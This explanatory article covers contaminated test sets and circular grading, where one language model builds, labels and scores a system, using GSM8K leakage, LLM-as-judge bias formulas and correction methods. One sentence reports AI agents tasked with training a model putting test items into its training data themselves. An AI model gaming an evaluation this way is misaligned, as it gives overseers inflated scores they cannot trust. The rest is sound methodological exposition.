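# When the same model tunes and grades a system: contaminated test sets and invalid scores

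## What a held-out test is for

In machine learning, a held-out test set consists of cases that developers keep away from a system while they build it. They then run the finished system on those cases, compare its outputs with the correct answers and report the share it got right, or a similar score. The system may be a single model, a prompt, an ordinary program or a pipeline of several parts. The score estimates how well the system will do on cases that nobody has collected yet, such as next month's emails or the next patient's scan. The estimate holds only if the test stayed separate from the work of building the system. That separation has become harder to keep since developers began using language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce new text) to build systems, write tests and mark the results.

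### Training, tuning and test sets

Developers usually start with a stock of labelled cases, each an input paired with the answer that counts as correct. The person or model that supplies the answer is the labeller. Developers divide the stock into three sets. A computer uses the training set to fit the system's internal numbers. Developers use the tuning set, which textbooks also call the validation or development set, to make their own decisions, such as how long to train, which wording of a prompt to keep, and which version to ship. They use the held-out test set for the final score. *PRAISE* (Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues, 2026), a guide for scientists who do not program, gives 64:16:20 as the conventional proportions but adds that there is no consensus on them.

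A held-out test scores a system on cases it did not learn from. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge course handout, points out that if the same cases always came back, some form of lookup would be enough and nobody would need machine learning.

Suppose a company wants to sort customer emails into complaints and everything else, and the two are equally common. Staff have labelled 1,000 emails. System A stores all 1,000 with their labels. If a new email exactly matches a stored one, A returns the stored label; otherwise it guesses at random. System B uses a crude rule and labels an email a complaint if it contains "refund", "broken" or "late". On the 1,000 emails, A is right every time and B is right on 850. Staff then label 200 emails that arrived later. A gets about 100 of them right, no better than chance, and B gets 168. A developer who looked only at the earlier scores, 100%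 against 85%, would deploy A, which is useless on new emails.

If 150 of the 200 test emails in the example had been copies of stored ones, A would have got all 150 right, plus about half of the other 50, for a score of about 87.5%. B would have stayed at about 85%. The leak would have put A at the top of the table without making it any better at handling new emails.

Many systems memorise part of their training data, a fault known as overfitting. Developers watch for it by measuring the error on both the training set and the tuning set during training. If the training error keeps falling while the tuning error starts to rise, the system has begun to store particular cases instead of learning what they have in common, and the developer stops training at about that point. Because the developer chose that point to give the lowest error on the tuning set, the error there is somewhat too low,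 and only a further set can give a fair figure. The same applies to any change a developer makes after seeing a result, which is why the Cambridge handout recommends using the test data once, if possible.

The rule also applies when nobody trains a model, because adjusting the prompt or settings is a form of tuning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, is for outside evaluators, who typically make only these adjustments to a finished language model. The guide recommends using a handful of items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score, with no overlap between them. It lists reporting results on the same data that guided the adjustments among the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

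Medicine has some of the clearest measurements of how memorising affects a score, because one patient often supplies many data points. The 2025 review *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* includes a result from Yagis and colleagues, who measured how accurately the disease was detected from brain scans after splitting the same data in two ways. Accuracy was 94% when they split by slice (a single cross-sectional image), so that slices of one person's brain could end up in both the training and test sets, but 66% when they split by person. A network can learn to recognise a particular patient by details such as scanner noise and head position, and then repeat the diagnosis it saw in training.

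Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, found the same thing in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. On a dataset of 14 patients and 14 healthy people, they cut each recording into five-second pieces and trained an image-recognition network on them. Accuracy was 86% when pieces from the same person were in both the training and test sets. It fell to 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, when all of a person's pieces were kept in one set. They also reviewed 95 published articles containing 119 evaluations, of which 74 had this or a related kind of leak, 25 had none, and the rest gave too little detail to judge. The median best accuracy was 97% in the evaluations with a leak and 86% in those without. Other differences between the studies could explain part of that gap, so the controlled comparison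 on the single dataset is better evidence.

### Two conditions for a test score

For a score to estimate performance on new cases, the test cases must have had no influence on the system, and the answers that count as correct must come from a source independent of it. (The cases also have to resemble those the system will meet in use. A badly chosen sample is a different fault, though, and keeping the test secret does not repair it.)

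Contamination is any path by which information about the test reaches the system before scoring. The most obvious path is for a test item, or a near copy of one, to turn up in the training data. Moritz Hardt recalls in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that statisticians wanted test sets locked in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. Language models now train on the internet, and an outside evaluator generally cannot find out which pages were included. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, is trying to make test sets private again. In July it launched a programme that runs submitted models on data their developers never receive, though at launch it had only three tests and results from one model.

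Repeated selection is a less visible way to contaminate a test set. The developer never trains on the test set, but runs many versions of a system on it and keeps the one that scores best. Part of that version's lead is luck on those particular cases.

Leaked questions and repeated selection both affect a test through its questions, so they can make the score misleading even if the answer key is entirely correct. The score is then accurate for the cases in the test but no longer indicates how the system would perform on others.

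An evaluation is circular when the labeller or judge is also part of the system, or helped to build it. Even if the questions are new, the score can be wrong about the cases in the test, because the problem lies in the answers used for grading. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of the ways grading by language model goes wrong in research on search engines, illustrates this with BM25, an old formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. If an evaluator defined the ten documents BM25 ranks highest as the relevant ones, BM25 would score ten out of ten on every query. Nobody would accept such a test, but it has the same structure as one in which a language model ranks the documents and the same model, with much the same instructions, decides which were relevant.

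The judge and the system can also be connected less directly. A developer may have used the judge's scores as a guide while building the system. The two may also be different versions from one model family, and Dietz and colleagues cite several studies in which judges gave higher scores to text from their own family where human assessors saw no difference in quality. Human labellers can lose their independence too, because people who see a model's answer before giving their own tend to conform to it, even when it is demonstrably wrong.

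A held-out test can fail because the system has already seen the questions or because the labeller tends to make the same mistakes as the system. New questions fix only the first problem, and fresh labels from people fix only the second. A developer who rewrites a prompt until a judge scores the outputs highly, then reports that judge's scores on the same cases, has both problems.

### Leakage in the sciences

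Contamination was a large problem well before people used language models as graders. The best-known count is in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023). They collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields, each reporting errors in how its own field used machine learning. Together the reviews identified 294 affected papers, and all 22 reported leakage.

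Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the errors they found into eight types under three headings. Four types are failures to separate training data from test data: having no test set, preparing both sets together, using the test set to choose input variables, and leaving duplicates across the two sets. The fifth is using an input that gives the answer away, such as predicting high blood pressure from whether the patient takes drugs for it. In the last three, the test cases do not match the scientific claim because they predate the training data, come from the same people as the training data, or form a skewed sample.

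They also reanalyzed published studies on predicting civil war. Every paper in their review that claimed a large advantage for complex models over logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, failed to reproduce because of leakage. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

By May 2024 the count had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list that Kapoor and Narayanan keep. In law, one review had found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers. These figures are minimums, since they include only fields where somebody looked for problems, and most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and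 Narayanan guess that a total of about 650 is "a vast underestimate".

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measures how much each kind of leak distorts a score by running clean and deliberately leaky versions of the same procedure on 2,047 datasets. The score is AUC, the chance that a system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Preparing training and test data together, which textbooks commonly warn against, moved the score by 0.005 at most. Choosing among models by their test scores added 0.040 on average and inflated the result on 92% of datasets. Memorisation, as when the training data contains copies of test rows, produced the largest distortions, above 0.07 at extreme settings, and their size depended on the model's capacity to store individual rows. All the datasets are tables of numbers and categories, and Roth leaves open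 whether the sizes carry over to text. The link between capacity and memorisation is still a concern for language models, because they can store a great deal.

None of the eight types covers an answer key that came from the system's own model. There was little reason to include one, because the answer in studies like these, such as a diagnosis or the outbreak of a war, normally comes from outside the system.

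### Language models as labellers and judges

A judge is a language model that scores a system's output or picks the better of two. The evaluator gives it the question, the output or outputs, usually a rubric that lists the scoring levels and the criteria for each, and sometimes a reference answer. A multiple-choice test does not need a judge, because a few lines of code can check the letter. A summary or a piece of advice has no single correct form, so a judge or a person has to grade it.

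Human labelers are slow and expensive, and they need training and coordination. A model produces labels almost at once, so developers can build bigger tests, cover more tasks, and rerun the tests after every change. The international network's guide lists consistency as another advantage, since one judge can apply the same criteria to every system. Microsoft has used OpenAI's models to label which results are relevant in its search engine Bing, and researchers have built whole test collections in which a model writes both the queries and the labels. Using a model can also protect privacy. The design company Canva needed to test search over its customers' private files, which its developers were not allowed to read, so it had a model invent the files and the queries.

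Researchers disagree about how far model labels can replace human ones. Studies often find that the two agree well, and some conclude that human assessors may no longer be necessary. Others doubt that the agreement is reliable enough, or that it will last as systems change. Much depends on whether the judge is related to the system it grades. Canva's search system contained no language model, so the model that wrote its tests could not be biased toward a related one, and the company afterwards checked improvements with real users. Valence, which sells AI coaching for the workplace, does have language models in its product. It reported that model judges inflated its scores compared with human assessments, and it now uses separate models to generate and to score, which it calibrates against human labels.

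Under the guide, evaluators should likewise check any judge against human judgements on a representative sample. This requires some of the human labelling that the judge was meant to replace, and Hardt's essay suggests that a judge can reduce labelling only to a limited extent anyway. Statistical methods can use a small number of human labels to correct a judge's bias, but when the systems under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

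Dietz and colleagues quote Soboroff's more fundamental objection to letting a model write the answer key, which is that doing so sets the model "as a ceiling on performance". A system loses marks for correct answers that the model got wrong and gains marks for sharing the model's mistakes.

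## A classifier built, labelled and graded by one model

Suppose a company wants its billing staff to see refund requests first. It asks a language model to write a classifier, a program that sorts support tickets into refund requests and everything else. The company has 2,000 recent tickets that the model has never seen, but nobody has time to read them. So it has the same model label the tickets, run the classifier on them and report the classifier's accuracy.

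The answer key comes from the model that built the system, even though no test question has leaked. Researchers can end up close to this position because human labels are expensive. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, human experts scored 15 of the 54 test directories of code. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, and every agent and judge came from one model family. The paper lists both facts among its limitations.

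### What the reported figure measures

Let *a* be the system's true accuracy, *b* the labeller's, and *c* the share of tickets that both get right. The reported figure counts a ticket as correct whenever the system and the labeller give the same answer. On a yes/no question, that happens when both are right and also when both are wrong. At least one of them is right on a share *a* + *b* − *c* of the tickets (adding the two accuracies counts the overlap twice), so both are wrong on the remaining 1 − *a* − *b* + *c*. Together:

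measured accuracy = *c* + (1 − *a* − *b* + *c*) = 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*c*

Suppose the classifier and the labeller are each right on 80% of the tickets. If their errors are independent, *c* is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the measured accuracy is 68%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, *c* is 0.8 and the measured accuracy is 100%, even though the classifier is still right on only 80% of the tickets.

| Tickets both get wrong (of 2,000) | Share both get right (*c*) | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
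|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 80 (independent errors) | 64% | 68% | 80% |
| 200 | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 400 (identical errors) | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Each mark is correct where the labeller is right and reversed where the labeller is wrong. The score is therefore too high if the system shares more than half of the labeller's errors, and too low if it shares fewer. At exactly half, the wrong answers marked right equal the right answers marked wrong, so the score is correct by luck. Adding more tickets would make the score more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

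How many errors the classifier and the labels share depends on how the classifier works. If it is only a prompt that sends each ticket back to the model with the instructions used for labelling, they will share nearly all of them. Keyword rules written by the model would probably share fewer, because rules fail in different ways from the model. Using a different model to label the tickets helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's, and separately built models often fail on the same cases.

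When there are more than two possible answers, two wrong answers can differ, so the measured accuracy is *c* plus the share of cases where both give the same wrong answer.

### When the better system scores lower

Suppose an engineer writes a second classifier that is right on 95% of the tickets. The labeller is right on 80% and the classifier errs on only 5%, so both are right on between 75% and 80% of the tickets. They can also agree on a wrong label for up to 5%, so the classifier's measured accuracy must lie between 75% and 85%. Even a flawless classifier would score only 80%, but the first classifier scores 100% if it copies the labeller's mistakes. A team that trusted these scores would keep the first classifier, which makes 400 mistakes, and drop the second, which makes 100.

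Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a general version in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If several systems are right wherever the labeller is right, and differ only in how many of the labeller's errors they avoid, then *c* equals *b* for each of them and the formula reduces to 1 − (*a* − *b*). Each additional point of true accuracy then lowers measured accuracy by a point, so the ranking is exactly reversed.

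To illustrate this, they took Claude Sonnet's answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and simulated better models by correcting some of the wrong ones. They then graded each set of answers against those of GPT-4, which is right on 84% of the exam. They also used Llama 3 70B (79% accurate) to grade the ten real models that ranked highest on a public leaderboard in July 2024. This badly scrambled the models' ranking but did not fully reverse it. Dietz and colleagues saw a milder effect when they re-sorted entries to a 2024 search competition with the same model that graded them.

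A much less accurate labeller can distort a ranking less if it makes its errors at random. Dorner and colleagues also simulated such a labeller, which was right only 60% of the time, and it left the MMLU ranking almost intact. The formula shows why, at least for yes/no questions. If the errors are independent, *c* is *a* × *b*, and the measured accuracy becomes (1 − *b*) + (2*b* − 1)*a*, which rises with *a* as long as the labeller is right more than half the time. Against labels that are 80% accurate, the two classifiers would score 68% and 77%. Both scores are too low and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 9, but the better classifier still scores higher.

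Agreeing with people most of the time, the usual defence of a model judge, does not guarantee accurate scores. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge whose marks are right at a rate *r* can still misstate a system's score by 1 − *r* in either direction. At 85% agreement, in the worst case, two systems less than 30 points apart could not be ranked safely. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, and separating those would take agreement above 99%. Real judges may do better than the worst case, but the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell whether they do.

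### Tuning against the labeller's mistakes

The labels mislead the team about a finished system, and they do more damage if the team also uses them for tuning.

Suppose the labeller wrongly says yes to tickets like "My refund arrived, thanks" because it says yes to any ticket containing the word "refund", and that 60 of the 2,000 tickets are mislabelled this way. An engineer notices that the classifier makes the same mistake and fixes it. True accuracy rises by 3 points and measured accuracy falls by 3. A team that keeps whatever raises the score will undo the fix. Tuning pushes the classifier towards the labeller's answers, whether they are right or wrong. If it continues until the classifier copies the labeller exactly, measured accuracy will be 100% and true accuracy 80%. A team that started with the 95% classifier, which scored 77%, would see its score rise by 23 points while true accuracy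 fell by 15.

Keeping half of the tickets out of tuning would not expose this, because the labeller makes the same kinds of mistake in both halves. A classifier that has learned those mistakes does well on both, so its held-out score does not fall below its tuning score as it would in ordinary overfitting.

### The labeller as a ceiling

The share that both get right cannot exceed the smaller of the two accuracies, so the formula gives a highest possible score of 1 minus the difference between *a* and *b*. A system can reach 100% only by giving the same answers as the labeller, which would make it exactly as accurate.

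In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) objects to model-written answer keys because they impose the same ceiling on scores. (Soboroff works at NIST, which has run search evaluations since 1991, but the article gives his own views.) He argues that deciding whether a document is relevant to a query is the same task a search engine performs, so a model good enough to write the answer key is good enough to be the search engine. If it were entered as one, it would get a perfect score. A better engine would have to disagree with the key somewhere, and would lose marks for each disagreement. By the same reasoning, a better model released later would score worse than the old one that wrote the key. Soboroff writes that "you are stuck in a loop" if the labelling model is also part of the system under test.

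One of his early experiments illustrates how such a key favours systems that resemble the rest. In 2001 he and two colleagues replaced human relevance judgments with a random choice from the documents that competing search systems had returned. The best systems then appeared to be among the worst. Other researchers later explained that the random choice favoured documents many systems had found, so the best systems lost marks for finding documents that others had missed.

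Human labels also limit the performance a benchmark can measure. Soboroff regards most "super-human" benchmark results as measurement error, since a system that outdid the people who wrote the answer key would be marked wrong where its answers were better than theirs. He still prefers human labels because search engines are meant to match human judgement.

The ranking goes wrong when one candidate shares the labeller's errors and the other doesn't. The ceiling alone doesn't cause this. If errors are independent, the 95% classifier still beats the 80% one, though both score far below the labeller's own 100%. Soboroff's advice addresses the case of shared errors, because he expects developers to build search systems from the same models that would do the labelling. He makes an exception for a labeller that has information the systems lack, such as a model trained on human judgments of the test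 topics.

### What 200 human labels are worth

The most direct fix is to pick 200 of the 2,000 tickets at random and have staff label them without seeing the model's answers. If the classifier is right on 80% of these tickets, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 5.5 points, so its true accuracy is probably between 74% and 86%. For the 95% classifier, the margin is about 3 points. So 200 human labels are enough to rank the two classifiers correctly, which 2,000 machine labels failed to do. Halving the margin would take 800 human labels.

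Staff make mistakes as well. If they are right on 95% of tickets, and their errors are unrelated to the classifier's, the agreement formula gives a system that is 80% accurate a score of 77%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for teams that know how often their staff err. It also notes that whenever human labels are used to adjust a model judge, the errors in those labels carry over into the adjustment.

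### Correcting machine labels with a human sample

After paying for 200 human labels, the team might still hope to use the other 1,800 machine labels. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluators don't correct machine labels properly. They either take a judge's output as the truth or use rough fixes, such as combining the results of several prompts. Asking the same model again does little to correct errors it makes every time.

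*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) offers a sounder method, developed for scientists with many machine predictions and few real measurements. It uses the human sample to estimate how far off the machine score is, then corrects the score by that amount. Suppose the labeller's errors are independent of the classifier's. Staff find the classifier right on 156 of their 200 tickets, or 78%. It scores only 66% against the machine labels for the same tickets, so those labels understate its accuracy by 12 points. It scores 68% against the machine labels on the other 1,800 tickets, and adding the 12 points gives a corrected estimate of 80%.

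The same sum can be written as 78 + (68 − 66). This is the human score plus a small adjustment because, judging by the machine labels, the 200 tickets were slightly harder for the classifier than the rest. The machine labels affect the result only through this adjustment. If the system and the labeller always agree, the machine score is 100% on both the 200 tickets and the 1,800, so the adjustment is 0. The estimate is then the human score of 78%, with the same margin as without any machine labels, however many of its own answers the model grades.

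The method from Angelopoulos and colleagues guarantees valid error margins whatever model supplied the labels. In its basic form, the guarantee requires that the human-labelled sample come from the same pool as the other cases, and that nobody used that sample to build the labeller. So the 200 human labels for the refund classifier must also stay out of tuning.

The correction can also make the estimate less precise, because each of the labeller's mistakes adds noise. In the refund case with independent errors, the margin grows from 5.5 points to 6.3. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the correction by a weight chosen from the data. Here the best weight is about 0.4, which makes the estimate 78 + 0.4 × 2 = 78.8% and cuts the margin to 4.8 points.

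A rival method comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen worked out in 1978 how to estimate the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. From a human sample they estimate the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it marks correct) and its specificity (the share of wrong answers it marks wrong). Then:

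true accuracy = (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the errors are independent, the refund labeller has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, and the formula corrects the measured 68% to 80%. If the errors are identical, the sensitivity is 1 and the specificity is 0, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

The table gives the margins of error for the 80% classifier, with 200 human labels and 1,800 further machine labels.

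| Method | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.3 points | 5.5 points |
| The same, with the best weight | 4.8 points | 5.5 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's formula | 9.9 points | no answer |

Lee and colleagues accept wider margins of error in exchange for robustness. If the human-labelled sample comes from an older batch on which the system's accuracy was different, prediction-powered inference can be biased, but Rogan and Gladen's formula still works as long as the judge's two error rates haven't changed. Evaluators may therefore be tempted to measure the error rates once and reuse them for every system.

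Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using the same correction for judge error across models can mislead, because a judge's error rates may depend on whose answers it is marking. Fiedler measures a judge's accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Applying the same correction to both models produced a confident estimate that the better one was worse. Weighted prediction-powered inference performed better in Fiedler's simulations because it uses human labels for each system separately.

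Circular evaluation is an extreme case of what Fiedler describes. If the team measured the labeller's error rates on an unrelated classifier and applied them to the classifier that copies the labeller's mistakes, the formula would return an accuracy of 133%.

Staff label the tickets, not the classifier's output, so the team can use the same 200 labels to score any number of finished classifiers. This is an advantage over systems that produce free text, where people have to grade each system's answers separately.

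### How much human labelling a judge can save

The saving in human labels depends on how closely the machine marks follow the true ones from case to case. Dorner and colleagues show that, with unlimited machine labels, the best possible correction makes each human label worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the true marks and the machine marks. For the 80% classifier, 200 human labels are worth 272 if its errors are independent of the labeller's, 233 if it shares half of the labeller's errors, and 200 if it shares all of them. The raw score happened to be exactly right in the case where it shares half. The correction can easily subtract a constant bias, but shared errors remove the information it needs.

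Their main theorem gives the conditions for the factor-of-two limit in Hardt's essay. If the judge's marks are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system is right, then ρ² is at most one half, and 1 / (1 − ρ²) is at most two. For a yes/no classifier, the limit applies whenever the labeller is no more accurate than the system. As a rough intuition, if the system fails on 400 tickets and the labeller mislabels at least 400, wrong labels are at least as common as the failures the labels are supposed to reveal.

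The theorem assumes that every mark is either right or wrong, that the human-labelled cases are a uniform random sample, and that the method is unbiased and uses only the marks, not the content of the cases. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference.

The limit drops to 1.125 for a system that is right wherever the labeller is right and also in some cases where the labeller is wrong. This is the situation in which rankings reverse. If the 95% classifier is wrong only where the labeller is also wrong, 200 human labels combined with the labeller's are as informative as 202 human labels alone.

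Measured savings were mostly below the limit. On MMLU, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B, a case the theorem does not cover. A factor of two would still be useful. One of NIST's search evaluations typically takes six contractors two to four weeks of judging, and a factor of two would halve that work, though contractors would still be needed.

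Lee and colleagues examined when their correction beats using the human labels directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, even in the most favourable case. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, none of the seven judges they tested qualified, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini did qualify. More judges will pass this test as they improve, but the limit of two depends on how the judge compares with the system, and the systems are improving too.

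Dorner and colleagues name some ways around the limit. The most important applies to tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because the judge can then be more reliable than the system even if the judge is the weaker model overall.

### When a model can write its own test

A model can safely write a test if the right answer is fixed before the model writes the question, or if something outside the model checks the answer. In both cases, the score doesn't depend on the model's judgment of what is correct.

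Canva's test of its search over private files works in the first way. Ellese Cotterill describes the method in *How to improve search without looking at queries or results*, published on Canva's engineering blog in November 2024. The task is to find a particular design that the user has made or seen before. Canva gives GPT-4o a topic and a type of design, such as a presentation, and has it write a title and then the text. A program then makes a query from the design, for instance by taking a few words and misspelling one or swapping in a synonym. Sometimes GPT-4o rewords the query. The right answer is the design that the query came from, so no person or machine has to judge relevance afterwards.

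Canva makes the test harder by adding decoys that the search engine has to rank below the target, such as older drafts of the target or designs that contain some of the query's words. The test fits the exception Soboroff allows, because information about where the query came from is available to the grader but not to the search engine.

Test questions can be unrealistic even when their answers are fixed in advance. Canva matched the mix of design types and the length of the text to overall statistics from real designs, but GPT-4o did not always follow instructions. When the engineers asked for titles of 12 to 15 words, it returned some of 9 or 10. It also often broke the rules for decoy titles, which matters more because a badly made decoy could match the query as well as the target does.

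Cotterill reports "robust alignment" between the test results and experiments on real users, for both good and bad changes, but gives no figures. The full test of more than 1,000 cases runs in under ten minutes, so engineers can try over 300 changes in the two to three days that one online experiment takes. They can then leave the final decision to the users.

The refund team could try the same approach, but it would have to be careful about how it set the correct labels. If it asked the model for "a ticket that mentions a refund without requesting one", the label would again depend on how the model interprets a request, and a model that misclassifies such tickets may well make the same mistake when writing them. It would be safer for staff to write a few hundred short sentences, half requesting a refund and half only mentioning one, and for the model to write only the rest of each ticket.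 If the billing system records which customers later confirmed that they wanted their money back, the team could also use those records to check the labels on real tickets.

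## GSM8K: test questions that leaked into training data

GSM8K is a public set of school mathematics problems. People wrote the questions and checked the answers, but the questions later appeared in the data that developers use to train language models. In the refund example, by contrast, the questions were new and the problem was the answer key.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has about 8,500 problems, 1,319 for testing and the rest for training. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, and the solver has to work out how many each person gets. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), one group of contractors wrote the problems and another solved them, and a problem went into the set only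 if the two answers matched.

GSM8K was hard for the models of 2021. Extrapolating from GPT-3, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 had, to solve 80% of the test problems after fine-tuning (further training on examples of one task). By June 2024 the best models were scoring above 95%. Models had certainly improved, but some of the rise could have come from training on the test problems, because OpenAI had put all the problems and their worked solutions on the public code-sharing site GitHub.

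### How the problems got into training data

BAAI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has explained how GSM8K test problems got into the training data for its 34-billion-parameter Aquila2 model. A team it had worked with several times recommended a mathematics dataset of more than two million samples. The team had removed duplicates and checked the quality, but nobody had looked for GSM8K. The dataset contained all 1,319 test problems, which made up less than 0.1% of the samples. BAAI withdrew the model's GSM8K results and searched all two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of its training data for 21 other test sets.

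Test problems can also get into training data without anyone copying them, because developers train models on text that other models wrote. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, searched popular training sets for reworded test problems. They found that CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, contained versions of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test. MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics problems, contained versions of 769 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a harder set than GSM8K. Some of these matches may be coincidence. One HumanEval problem, for example, is to add up the numbers from 1 to n, a standard beginner's exercise that a model could easily produce without having been trained on HumanEval. Training on such a match still gives a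 system the answer to a test problem. More recently, AI agents assigned to train a model have put test items into the training data themselves.

### GSM1k, a fresh set of the same difficulty

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured how far leaked questions had distorted GSM8K scores. They worked at Scale AI, which supplies human-labelled data, and commissioned 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, called GSM1k. They ran about 60 models on both sets. A model that has partly memorised GSM8K should do worse on GSM1k, while one that has learned to do the arithmetic should score about the same on both.

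The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. The writers, who were not allowed to use chatbots, saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the writer's answer, and Scale discarded any problem where the answers differed. That step and a final audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. Because models do worse with large numbers, the researchers dropped another 170 so that the answers would be similar in size to those in GSM8K.

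They also checked directly whether the two sets match. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. A third check, on two models trained before GSM8K came out, is weaker than it sounds because one of them was GPT-2, whose largest version solves fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

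The table gives some of the results, in percent correct.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

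Yi-6B-Chat's score dropped the most from GSM8K to GSM1k. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral models also did worse on GSM1k at nearly every size, while the leading models of the time showed no clear drop. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost about 6 points but still solved half of the GSM1k problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

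The gaps for individual models are less certain than the pattern across model families. For a model that is right about 75% of the time, chance can produce a gap of up to 3.4 points between sets of this size. The gaps also changed when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a different prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, and a DeepSeek mathematics model went from scoring 3 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K to scoring 6 points lower. The DeepSeek model's GSM8K score rose from 19% to 76% with the second prompt, so the first comparison probably measured little more than whether it wrote its answers in the expected format.

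To find out whether memorisation caused the drops, the researchers computed the probability that each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test problems. Models tend to give a higher probability to text they have trained on. The rank correlation between this probability and the size of the drop was 0.36. (The abstract gives the figure as r², but the analysis shows that it is the correlation itself.) Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), was 0.29. This means that in a random pair of the models, the one that assigned the higher probability to the GSM8K problems also had the larger drop about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

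The link is real but modest, and some models don't fit it. Math-Shepherd had the second-largest drop but assigned the test problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned them a high probability and showed hardly any drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked problems are probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have collected training data that resembles GSM8K, or trained several versions of a model and released the one that did best on it.

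The leading models may have shown no drop because their developers cleaned the training data more carefully, or because the models were good enough at arithmetic that having seen the problems made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and Mistral probably didn't clean the data for that model alone. Memorising the old problems could also add at most 7 points to the score of a model that can solve 93% of new ones. The absence of a gap is therefore good evidence that a model's score was about right, even though the test may still have leaked into its training data.

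Scale kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025, because it expected grade-school arithmetic to be too easy by then to distinguish between models. To test closed models, it had to send the questions to the companies that run them, so it held back a few extra problems in case those companies trained on the ones they received.

### Looking for the leak itself

Testing a model on new questions shows how much its score is inflated, but this is expensive and doesn't reveal the cause. Researchers can also look for traces of the test in the training data or in the model.

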